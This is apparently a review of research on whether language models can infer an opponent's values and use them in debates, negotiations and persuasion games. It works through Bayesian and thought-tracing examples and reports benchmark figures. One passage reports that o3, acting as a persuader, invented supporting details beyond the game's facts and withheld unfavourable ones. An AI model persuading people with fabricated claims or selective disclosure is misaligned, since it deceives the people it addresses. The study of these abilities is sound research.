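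The result also depends on A's guesses about how each kind of debater talks. Suppose A thought a debater with no stake had only a 0.1 probability of accepting state-funded limiters, perhaps because it had been told never to concede a point. The final estimates would then be 0.30 for liberty, 0.52 for fairness and 0.17 for side only. To make good guesses, A needs to know how often debaters concede points for tactical reasons, which it cannot learn from B's remarks alone.

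Bayes' rule also cannot give a high probability to an explanation that A has not considered. Suppose A adds a fourth hypothesis, that B cares about both liberty and fairness, and gives it the same starting probability as the others. A thinks such a debater would make the first remark with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.6. The new hypothesis then gets a probability of 0.49, well ahead of the rest. Nothing in the original calculation obviously showed that the best explanation was missing, because the probabilities of the three hypotheses still added up to 1.

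### Why a question can be worth more than an argument

The fairness and side-only hypotheses are tied at 0.39. Another argument for limiters, such as new figures on road deaths, would probably not help A decide between them, because B is likely to object whatever it cares about. If A expects an objection with probability 0.9 under all three hypotheses, hearing one will not change its estimates.

A could instead ask whether cyclists should have to buy their own helmets, a topic on which B has no side to defend. Suppose B might object that poorer cyclists could not afford them, and would do so with probability 0.7 if it puts fairness first and 0.1 otherwise. If B raises the objection, the estimate for fairness rises to 0.82. If B does not, the estimate for fairness falls to 0.17 and the estimate for "side only" rises to 0.52. Either answer breaks the tie, and A can then decide whether a subsidy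 is worth proposing.

*Discovering Inconsistency Through Examination Dialogues* (Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon, 2005) studies conversations built around questions of this kind. A teacher may use such a conversation to find out how well a student understands a subject, and a debater may use one to expose contradictions in an opponent's values. In *Asking the Right Question*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2008) explain that the aim is to discover a person's reasons for their beliefs, rather than the beliefs themselves. B's opposition to limiters is already clear, so A needs to find the reasons for it.

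B may refuse to discuss helmets, or may give whatever answer helps its case. But even an insincere answer can be useful. In *Credibility and its Attacks*, Venant, Asher and Dégremont point out that a politician may ask a question they already know the answer to because they want the opponent to commit to that answer. If B says that cyclists should pay for their own safety equipment, A can record that as a commitment. B will then find it harder to object to the cost of limiters, whatever it really values.

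### Keeping the hypotheses in words

A language model can track its hypotheses in ordinary sentences rather than in a table of probabilities. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called thought-tracing. The method is based on sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique that estimates something hidden by keeping several weighted guesses and revising them as evidence arrives.

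The method was designed to follow the thoughts of people in stories and conversations, but A could use it in the limiter debate. A would read B's opening statement and write four hypotheses, each with a weight of one quarter. One might be "B objects to anything that overrules a careful driver", and another "B thinks poorer drivers will bear the cost". A would then rewrite each hypothesis in light of B's next turn.

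A would then judge how likely B's latest remark was under each hypothesis by choosing one of six options, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". Kim and colleagues found that this worked better and gave steadier results than calculating the likelihood from the probabilities the model assigns to words. The program would convert the choices into numbers and scale them so that the weights add up to 1.

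If one or two hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set of four from the old ones. Heavier hypotheses are more likely to be drawn, so weak ones tend to disappear and strong ones may appear twice. If the hypotheses become too similar, the program paraphrases them, although this will not bring back an explanation that has dropped out. Finally, for each turn, the language model writes a summary that reflects the weights.

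Thought-tracing only approximates Bayes' rule, and one of its shortcuts could matter in a debate. The language model uses B's remark to rewrite each hypothesis, then scores the hypothesis on how well it explains the same remark. Suppose A's hypothesis is that B objects to anything that overrules a driver, and B then accepts limiters paid for by the state. In the worked example, the liberty hypothesis fell from 0.33 to 0.10 after this remark. A language model could instead rewrite it as "B cares about drivers' freedom but will make an exception if the device is free", and rate the remark as very likely under that version.

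A full version of sequential Monte Carlo would correct for this by adjusting the weights. Kim and colleagues omitted this adjustment because it requires probabilities that most companies do not give users of their models. A could reduce the problem by scoring each hypothesis before rewriting it.

The weights still appear to help. Kim and colleagues gave all four hypotheses equal weight throughout, using three language models on three tests of theory of mind. Scores fell by between 1.8 and 9 points in eight of the nine comparisons and stayed the same in the other. Asking the model to correct its earlier hypotheses usually lowered the scores too.

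However, the method tracked beliefs better than goals, which are closer to values. In one test, models read about a person searching a home for an object and answered questions about what the person believed and what they were looking for. When four models received the traced hypotheses, all of them improved on the belief questions but did worse on the goal questions. When the models also reasoned step by step before answering, three of the four did better on goals than they had without any help.

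Kim and colleagues noticed that the models often made the same mistake when they answered wrongly. If the person kept coming across an object without picking it up, the models guessed that the person wanted it. The person more likely didn't want it, since someone who has found what they want stops searching. A could make a similar mistake in a debate by assuming that B cares most about drivers' control because the transcript mentions it often. If A offers an override switch three times and B changes the subject each time, B's lack of interest suggests that control is not its main concern.

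## How well do language models infer what another party values?

Researchers can check whether a model has inferred another party's values correctly only if they know what those values are, and in debates they seldom do. Most of the evidence therefore comes from written persuasion dialogues, negotiations in which researchers set the parties' preferences, and games with hidden roles.

### Reading a persuasion dialogue

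In *PersuasiveToM*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 525 short dialogues in which one character tries to persuade another. In one, Bob wants Alice to come on a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice would rather go shopping. The models answered multiple-choice questions about what each character wanted, what each thought the other's attitude was, and what each intended by a particular remark. Three graduate students provided a human baseline.

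| Question | Random guessing | Range of the eight models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's desire | 50% | 59–99% | 100% |
| Persuader's belief about the target's attitude | 25% | 66–89% | 92% |
| Persuader's intention | 17% | 40–46% | 78% |
| Target's desire | 33% | 50–71% | 85% |
| Target's belief about the persuader's attitude | 25% | 64–80% | 88% |
| Target's intention | 25% | 82–89% | 94.5% |

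Bob wants the same thing throughout, and most models identified it easily. Alice's willingness to go on the tour changes as Bob talks, and models were much worse at tracking this. GPT-4o had the highest score on the other five questions but the lowest on this one. Errors were most common in the middle of a dialogue, when the target had started to consider the proposal without accepting it. B would be at a similar point in the limiter debate if it said it might accept limiters paid for by the state.

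The models were worst at identifying the persuader's intentions. They had to choose among six persuasion techniques, such as stressing that something is rare or appealing to authority. Most models chose the option about concessions, promises or benefits too often. Yu and colleagues suspect that training models to be safe and polite causes this bias. A debater with the same bias might mistake a tactical remark by B for an offer to compromise.

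A debater needs a correct picture of its opponent's values at every turn, so it also matters how often a model gets through a whole dialogue without a mistake. GPT-4o answered every question about the target's desire correctly in 19% of dialogues, compared with 61% for people. When the prompt told GPT-4o to think step by step, its accuracy on individual questions rose from 50% to 69%, but the share of dialogues without a mistake fell to 7%.

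These dialogues are easier than a debate in one respect, since the target always ends up agreeing to the proposal or at least considering it. The questions are also narrower than questions about values. A model can work out that Alice wants to go shopping without knowing whether she values pleasure more than learning.

### Recovering preferences from offers

Negotiation experiments come closer to testing whether a model can recover a ranking of values. The researchers give each party a weight for every issue and a score for every option, so they can compare an estimate with the truth. The value of a deal o to a party is

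U(o) = Σ W_i × V_i(o)

where W_i is the weight of issue i and V_i(o) is how much the party likes what the deal gives it on that issue.

Suppose A and B negotiate over limiters instead of debating them, and B makes these four offers:

| Share of time used | Who pays | Override switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The state | Always available |
| 0.25 | The state | Always available |
| 0.5 | The state | Emergencies only |
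| 0.75 | The state | None |

The classical Frequentist estimator assumes that negotiators hold firm on what matters to them and give way on the rest. Whenever a negotiator's position on an issue stays the same from one offer to the next, the estimator adds 1 − t to that issue's score, where t is the share of time used. If both scores start at zero, payment gets 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.5 and the override switch gets 0.75. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33, so B appears to care twice as much about who pays as about the override switch.

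Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, gave the same task to eight language models that had no special training for it. The models saw one side's offers but no conversation. The offers came from 60 negotiations, each at most 20 rounds long, between four scripted programs. The researchers chose these programs because they make concessions somewhat as people do.

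The researchers then ranked every possible deal by its estimated value and compared this with the true ranking. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical. They also tested a second classical method, Scientist, which compares blocks of offers instead of consecutive pairs. The averages for the eight models in this table are calculated from the published scores:

| Scenario | Average of eight models | Best model | Frequentist | Scientist |
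|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.75 | 0.80 (o4-mini) | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Fruit | 0.78 | 0.83 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.67 | 0.76 (o4-mini) | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Holiday | 0.74 | 0.80 (GPT-4o) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Island | 0.69 | 0.85 (Grok 3) | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The scores reported by Kuru and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that language models generally outperform the classical methods in most scenarios. The best model beats both classical methods in Car and Holiday, but only ties with Scientist in Fruit and Energy, and loses to both in Island. A negotiator would also have to choose a model before seeing the results, and none of the eight models averages as high across the five scenarios as the Frequentist estimator, which scores 0.78. Much of its lead comes from Island, where the parties' interests conflict most. Several models also gave erratic results there,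 while the classical methods were steady.

Some models estimated how strongly a party preferred one deal to another more accurately than the Frequentist estimator did. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error ranged from 0.13 to 0.22 across the scenarios, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for the estimator. A more accurate estimate would help one party judge how much it has to offer the other in return for a concession.

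However, the prompt included the assumptions that early offers reflect a party's ideals and that the issues on which it rarely changes its position matter most to it, so the models did not have to discover these patterns themselves. The classical methods rest on essentially the same assumptions, and the scripted programs largely followed them.

### Adding what the parties say

Negotiators usually talk as well as make offers. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, use Bayes' rule to combine the two kinds of evidence. Their program keeps a list of hypotheses about each opponent. Each hypothesis specifies how much the opponent cares about every issue and which options it likes. After an offer d and a remark z, the program updates each hypothesis h:

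P(h | d, z) ∝ P(d | h) × P(z | h) × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

To calculate P(d | h), the program assumes that the opponent starts with high demands and lowers them over time. An offer is likely under a hypothesis if its value to the opponent is close to the level expected at that stage. To calculate P(z | h), a language model first reduces the remark to a topic and an attitude, such as "who pays" and "prefer". The likelihood of a remark in favour of an issue is the share of the total weight that the hypothesis gives to that issue.

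Suppose B says that the cost to drivers is important. If cost has a weight of 0.6 under the fairness hypothesis and 0.2 under the liberty hypothesis, this remark triples the odds of fairness over liberty. The formula treats the offer and the remark as independent once the hypothesis is fixed, so the program may count the same evidence twice if B is merely describing the offer it has just made.

Konishi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated negotiation between six parties over a sports facility, with GPT-4.1 playing every part. The leading party estimated the scores that the other five gave each option. The table shows the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimated and true scores, so lower is better.

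| Method | Average error | Error for the mayor | Error for the environmental party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and remarks combined | 159 | 159 | 201 |
| Offers only (classical Bayesian method) | 189 | 112 | 324 |
| GPT-4.1's direct estimate | 163 | 167 | 129 |

Estimating a party's values from its remarks as well as its offers reduced the average error by about 16% compared with using offers alone. This combined method was only very slightly more accurate than asking GPT-4.1 directly, and neither approach was best for every party. The better estimates also made little difference to the negotiation when only the leading party used them. All six parties agreed in 46% of runs with the combined method and 45% with offers alone.

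A debater reveals what it will and won't give up, even though it doesn't make numbered offers. If B repeatedly concedes points about how a limiter should work but never concedes on who pays for it, A can infer, much as the Frequentist estimator would, that B cares more about who pays. However, the method needs several such choices, and a short debate may contain only one or two.

### Finding an unstated premise

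Working out a premise that an opponent has left unstated is closer to what a debater has to do. *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid* (Ku, Shin and colleagues, 2025) uses 444 arguments, each with a claim, a reason and two premises that might link them. One argument says that young people's votes matter because all votes matter. The unstated premise could be that many young people vote, or that many do not. Both sound plausible, so a model has to work out which one the speaker had in mind.

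GPT-4o-mini attempted the task alone and in debates between two copies, which had up to ten rounds to agree on a premise. In some debates, each copy defended the premise it chose as more convincing. In others, the researchers assigned the copies opposite premises, though either copy could switch later.

| Set-up | Correct premise |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| RoBERTa, an older language model trained on the task | 76% |
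| One copy of GPT-4o-mini | 79% |
| Two copies that chose their premises, taking turns | 87% |
| Two copies that chose their premises, writing simultaneously | 84% |
| Two copies with assigned premises, taking turns | 70% |
| Two copies with assigned premises, writing simultaneously | 72% |

When the copies took turns and chose their own premises, they corrected 49 of the single model's mistakes and made 15 new ones. With assigned premises, they corrected 35 and made 77 new ones. Ku and colleagues found that copies assigned a weak premise often defended it too forcefully, and sometimes persuaded the other copy to accept it. Debates that ended without agreement also counted as wrong, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

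If arguing for an assigned side makes a model worse at interpreting arguments, debater A might do better to have a separate copy of itself, with no side to defend, work out what B is assuming.

The task is still easier than recovering B's hidden commitments, because A would then have to think of the candidate premises itself, and more than one might fit. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) uses a logic solver to help select the missing premise by checking what follows logically. But logic alone cannot always identify the premise B has in mind. When B objects that limiters burden blameless drivers, its conclusion follows if it is wrong to restrict such drivers, and also if it is wrong to charge them. A solver could accept either premise, but they point to different values.

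### Guessing a hidden role

In the limiter debate, B may have no stake beyond its assigned side. To detect this, A has to infer B's role from what B says. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem with a word game called Undercover-V. Five of the six players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a similar one, such as "apple". No player knows at the start who the spy is, so even the spy has to work out its own role. Each player describes its word in a sentence, then everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. The spy wins if it survives until only two players remain or if the votes are tied for three rounds in a row.

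The researchers compared three kinds of player, using four language models. The simplest reasoned directly from the descriptions. The second inferred everyone's role before deciding what to say or how to vote. The most elaborate also guessed the other side's word and used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical reasoning, to test descriptions against the words. In a tournament, their win rates as spy were 9.6%, 13.8% and 17.1% respectively.

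These figures suggest that reasoning explicitly about roles helps, but they do not measure how often a player identified the spy correctly. Quan and colleagues also calculated an "attributional score", which rises when a player's descriptions are closer to the majority's word than to the spy's and resemble the other players' descriptions. A player could therefore score well by echoing the others, without correctly inferring anyone's role.

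### Persuading without understanding

De Wynter and Yuan (2025) argue in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* that a model's success in a debate does not show that it understands its opponent. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a language model and 13 between two models. In most of them, the model followed rules for educational debate, based on an earlier system by Mackenzie. Before each turn, it wrote down what it believed about its opponent's position and strategy.

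Listeners who heard recordings of the debates without knowing that AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time. Those who knew that at least one debater was an AI reported a change about 34% of the time. Each group had only five people, so these percentages are rough.

To test understanding, de Wynter and Yuan asked four models to assess the transcripts, for example by judging whether a speaker's reasons were relevant and whether the speaker had answered the counterarguments. They compared the models' answers with those of five professional annotators on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.86 on these questions. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question.

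The models were also less consistent. The debater they gave the most points was also the one they named as the winner only 55% of the time on average, compared with 73% for human annotators.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can persuade without understanding the dialogue. However, they used different models for debating and for assessment, so that no model would favour its own text. The study therefore doesn't show that the same model was persuasive and failed to understand. It also didn't compare the debaters' notes about their opponents with what those opponents actually thought. Still, it gives a reason not to treat a debater's persuasiveness as proof that it has an accurate picture of its opponent.

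### Opponents who adapt or conceal

In most of these tests, the model reads a finished record and cannot ask questions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for tests in which models must reason about each other while they interact. Nearly all the models in these studies are also old by 2026 standards.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested a newer one, GPT-5.4, on a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The opponents were programs that learned from the player's choices, and the researchers knew exactly what each program expected the player to do next. GPT-5.4 read records of these games and estimated that expectation as a probability. Its typical error was about 0.16, whereas answering 0.5 every time would have given an error of about 0.11. The programs' expectations seldom moved far from 0.5, which makes this baseline hard to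 beat. Even so, the result suggests that tracking a changing opponent remains difficult for more recent models, at least in this game. (GPT-5.4 did predict and choose better when the researchers told it what the opponent expected.)

Two other studies from 2026 deal with values directly. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) uses a language model to score speeches from AI-generated debates on Schwartz's ten basic values. The debaters' prompt assigns them sides but no value priorities, so the scores describe the values in the speeches rather than any underlying ranking. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) is closer to A's task. Its agents discuss a social-media comment in private, and each must infer its partner's values from the partner's replies before answering. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and an agent can say that it does not yet have enough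 information.

B may also have a reason to hide its values. If A learns that B cares mainly about poorer drivers, A can propose a subsidy and leave B with little to argue. To avoid this, B might pretend to care about liberty or stay vague. The negotiation method of Konishi and colleagues relies on opponents' statements being broadly true, and Undercover-V forbids lying, so neither study measures how well a model handles an opponent who misrepresents its values.

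## Can language models turn that knowledge into better moves?

Suppose agent A has worked out that agent B opposes speed limiters because it puts fairness first. A gains nothing from this unless it argues differently, for example by proposing a subsidy instead of quoting more figures on road deaths. In a six-party negotiation simulated by Konishi and colleagues, better estimates of the other parties' preferences barely changed how often everyone agreed.

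Besides modelling its opponent accurately, a debater therefore has to use that model to choose its next move, and it may have to fill gaps in the model, usually by asking questions. A language model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Debater A could have a correct list of B's priorities and ignore it, or it could tailor its arguments well but never ask B what it cares about.

The best evidence comes from a persuasion game, a bargaining experiment and a project that trained a model to persuade. None of them is a debate in which both sides defend a case and a judge decides.

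### Choosing which facts to disclose

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

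The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things. The value of a proposal p to the target is

V(p) = Σ v(a) × u(p, a)

where v(a) is 1 if the target likes a, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent. Similarly, u(p, a) is 1 if the proposal increases a, −1 if it decreases it and 0 if it has no effect. An effect that the target doesn't know about also counts as 0.

The researchers set up every game so that neither silence nor full disclosure would work. The target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want. If it learned everything, it would switch to another one the persuader doesn't want. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and does not learn two others.

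In this invented game with the same structure, A wants B to choose compulsory limiters. B likes road safety, drivers' freedom and affordability. "Unknown" marks the four effects that B doesn't know about at the start.

| Proposal | Safety | Freedom | Affordability | Value to B at the start | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory limiters | +1 | −1 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
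| Dashboard warnings | +1 | 0 | −1 (unknown) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| More speed cameras | +1 (unknown) | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

B initially favours dashboard warnings. If A tells B that limiters would make driving cheaper and that warnings would make it more expensive, B switches to limiters. Either fact alone would produce a tie, and the target in the first experiment kept its earlier choice when options tied. If A then mentions both advantages of cameras, B chooses cameras.

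A has to know what B values to pick the right facts. If B cared only about freedom, the two facts about affordability wouldn't change B's choice. A also has to know what B has already heard, because repeating a known fact doesn't change B's choice.

A persuader that disclosed facts at random would rarely win. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two spoil the result and five make no difference. If the persuader names n facts at random, possibly repeating itself, its chance of success is

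(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts. The part in brackets is the chance of naming both necessary facts if neither spoiling fact is named. The result is highest at six facts, where it is about 7.5%. In the first experiment, Moore and colleagues rounded the chance level up to 10%.

The target in that experiment was a program called the "rational bot". It answered questions about its values and knowledge truthfully and treated everything the persuader disclosed as true, but it never volunteered information and ignored rhetoric. The persuader was either a person or o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In some games the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge, and in others it had to ask about them. The table gives results from about 200 games for each persuader in each condition.

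| | Target's values and knowledge shown | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Success, o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Success, people | 22% | 29% |
| Questions per game, o3 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions per game, people | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Disclosures per game, o3 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Disclosures per game, people | 2.4 | 2.5 |

When o3 could see what the target valued and knew, it was about three times as successful as people, but it did no better than chance when it had to find this out. It asked fewer questions than people and disclosed about twice as many facts, which made it more likely to reveal something that worked against its goal.

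One published game shows how this happened. o3 opened by praising its proposal for speeding up the development of language models and raising public trust in them. It asked about the target's preferences only in its fourth message, after disclosing four effects. The target then replied that it disliked both faster development and public trust. o3 answered that faster progress would shorten a risky period, an argument the target bot was built to ignore.

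People had a different weakness. Seeing the target's values did not help them, which suggests they had trouble working out which facts to disclose. They also failed in most games when the values were hidden, although a minority of participants won every game they played.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same pattern with o1, the model before o3. People did better than o1 at the main task, but o1 did better when the task required little inference about the target. The 2026 study reused the human games from the 2025 study, so only the o3 results in the comparison are new.

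Moore and colleagues say o3 lacked "planning theory of mind", the ability to work out how mental states cause behaviour and to plan ways of changing them. They suggest that o3 instead matches visible preferences to suitable arguments, but they accept that the results could have other causes, such as poor planning over several steps, limited working memory or a conversational style that doesn't suit an unhelpful partner.

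The bot's errors may also have affected the results. It used GPT-4o to recognise when a message asked a question or disclosed a fact. When the researchers checked 74 messages from across their experiments, GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater classed as disclosures.

### Persuading people instead of a program

In the second experiment, human targets replaced the bot. Each received a set of values to act on and could earn a bonus for choosing the best proposal according to those values. In the third, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

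| Target | Persuader | Success, values shown | Success, values hidden | Questions per game, values hidden | Disclosures per game, values hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People with assigned values | People | 35% | 34% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% | 43% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People with their own values | People | 54% | 37% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

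o3 almost stopped asking questions, yet with values hidden it did far better than it had against the bot. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in both experiments when it could see the target's values, but in neither when it couldn't.

Part of the explanation is that people are more helpful than the bot. They often tell the persuader what they want without being asked. They may also settle a tie in the persuader's favour, whereas the bot kept its earlier choice.

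Choosing the right facts based on what people volunteered can't explain many of o3's wins in the second experiment's hidden-values games. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen from the facts disclosed in each conversation. In these games, it would have accepted the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. If o3 had chosen the right facts, they should have persuaded the bot too.

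In the second experiment, the human targets o3 tried to persuade never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the bot's choice, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. The persuader's proposal can be better for the target without being the best available. In the example above, B values limiters more than warnings but less than cameras.

o3 also supported its claims with details that went beyond the effects listed in the game. In a conversation about ocean energy, it told a person that the turbines' frames would serve as artificial reefs and that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. (Whether it is honest to invent details or withhold facts is a separate question.) Elsewhere it seemed to work on the target's values, arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. Neither tactic requires an accurate model of the listener.

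The percentages for human targets are less certain than those for the bot. Moore and colleagues excluded games in which the target's first choice did not match their values, which removed about half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third. Only 18 games remained for o3's 94% figure, and 23 for its 43%. When the researchers put the excluded games back, the difference between those two conditions was no longer statistically significant, but o3's lead over people in the third experiment became significant even with values hidden.

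MindGames also differs from a debate in that nobody argues against the persuader. In a debate, an opponent could bring up the advantages of speed cameras if A kept quiet about them. A debater therefore gains less from withholding facts, but it must still choose which of its own arguments to spend time on.

### Bargaining with the other side's priorities in hand

o3 did well when it could see the target's values, so one might expect any capable model to profit from a correct list of its opponent's priorities. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this in negotiations over a car. Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, played both the buyer and the seller. They had to agree on ten terms, including the price, the delivery date, the model of car, the warranty and the allowance for the buyer's old car.

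The researchers gave each side its own weights for these terms, drawn at random within limits. The buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one, for example, but either might care more about another term. Depending on the condition, neither side, one side or both received a list that sorted the other's preferences into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice to treat the other side's critical items as leverage and never to concede them without getting something in return.

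Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it replies. Another language model read this reasoning and recorded the negotiator's beliefs about the other side, such as that it wanted a lower price. A belief counted as correct if it concerned one of the other side's five most important terms and got the direction right. Informed buyers reached an accuracy of about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. Even uninformed negotiators did better than chance. For informed negotiators, accuracy mostly measures whether they took notice of a list in their own prompt, not how well they infer the other side's values.

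The researchers then measured what each new offer gave and gained. The concession towards the other side is

c = Σ max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

The sum covers every term f that the negotiator mentions when reasoning about the other side. d_f is 1 if it believes the other side wants more of f and −1 if it believes the other side wants less, and Δ_f is how much its offer on f has changed. The negotiator's own gain is

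g = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

where the sum covers its K most important terms. The sign of θ_k is positive if the negotiator wants more of term k and negative if it wants less.

Suppose a seller cuts its asking price by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, believing that the buyer wants a lower price. The concession is −1 × −0.1 = 0.1, where −1 stands for that belief. Suppose also that the seller's two most important terms are a high price and a late delivery date. If it changes only the price, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05. If it also moves the delivery date later by 0.3, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1, because the later date more than makes up for the lower price.

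Cosentino and colleagues found that this second pattern was uncommon. When negotiators made a concession, they typically gained almost nothing or lost value in the same offer. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get less back for its concessions than the other side did.

These measures could overlook some good bargaining. They count each of the top priorities equally, so a party that gave up ground on its fourth priority to gain slightly less ground on its first would appear to have lost. They would also leave out a concession that the other side made in return in a later turn. The final deals provide a separate check. The next table shows their scores for 100 negotiations in each condition, from 0 (no better for the party than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

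| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the buyer made almost no difference, but informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The seller's own score fell by 0.044, which could more easily be due to chance.

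Sellers seem to have treated the buyer's priorities as requests to satisfy. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended little on how much either side cared about price, and much more on the first price proposed.

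The prompt may have encouraged sellers to be accommodating, since it described making a deal as important and any deal better than walking away as worth having. But buyers received the same instructions and tended to hold back on what they believed the sellers wanted, so the prompt alone does not explain the difference between the two roles.

Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another 2025 model. Informing the seller again raised the buyer's score, by 0.070, and did not help the seller. But this time the buyers, like the sellers, moved their offers towards what they believed the other side wanted, so the buyers' firmness in the main experiment may be particular to Qwen3.

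The researchers also tried to make the negotiators trade. Before each offer, both sides had to fill in a template with one thing to concede, one thing to demand and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". When both sides were also given each other's priorities, the template raised the seller's average score from 0.440 to 0.463 and lowered the buyer's from 0.725 to 0.696. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. That increase may be due to chance, since the share also differed between two runs of what appears to be the same uninformed condition, at 13% and 5%.

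The template also did not make the deals more efficient. A deal is efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The average distance from an efficient deal was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it.

In one negotiation, the buyer offered to adjust the down payment in exchange for a $7,000 allowance on its old car. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each offer was a reasonable trade on its own, but the seller's undid the buyer's and the two were no closer to agreement.

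When both sides had the lists of priorities, their deals did come closer to being efficient, with the average distance from efficiency falling from 0.084 to 0.053. That would count as success for debaters who want to reach a good joint answer, but a debater who wants to win needs something more. If A knows that B cares about poorer drivers and offers a subsidy straight away, B may accept it and go on opposing limiters. A would do better to ask first whether a subsidy would end B's opposition.

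### Training a persuader to use an opponent model

The negotiators were told how to use their information but were not trained to use it. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained a small model to use what it learned about its listener. Their persuader is a version of Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It has three turns to convince another model, the persuadee, of a claim that the persuadee initially opposes.

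The opponent model comes from two components. The counterclaim predictor prompts the persuader to list reasons someone might have for the opposite view. The attitude predictor, a separate small classifier, uses the conversation to estimate how far the persuadee agrees with each reason on a five-point scale. In the limiter debate, A's prompt might then include estimates that B strongly agrees that limiters are expensive for poorer drivers and is undecided about whether they are unreliable.

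The attitude predictor chose exactly the right point on the scale 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 40% when prompted to do the same task.

To measure success, the researchers asked the persuadee how far it agreed with the claim Q and with its opposite, ¬Q, on a scale from 0 to 4. They combined the two answers into

S = 0.5 + [s(Q) − s(¬Q)]/8

Asking about both claims guards against a model that agrees with whatever it reads. If B rates "all cars should have limiters" at 1 and the opposite claim at 3, S is 0.25. If B later rates both at 2, S rises to 0.5, so the persuader has shifted B by 25 percentage points.

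Han and colleagues trained the persuader by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The main reward for a successful turn was the shift it produced, divided by the largest shift still possible. Moving the persuadee from 0.25 to 0.5 earned 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33, while moving it from 0.75 to 1 earned the full reward of 1. Smaller rewards and penalties discouraged repetition, excessive length and bad formatting.

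The next table gives the average shift when the persuadee was Qwen2.5-7B, the model used in training. The first five persuaders had no special training in persuasion.

| Persuader | Without the opponent model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.44 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.31 | 9.56 |
| GPT-4o | 10.17 | 11.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.40 | 11.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.92 | 13.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after ToMAP training | 14.47 | 19.19 |

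Before training, the information did not help Qwen2.5-3B. Some of the larger models gained a little from it, but GPT-4o gained slightly more from a prompt that simply told it to think for longer, which raised its score to 12.10.

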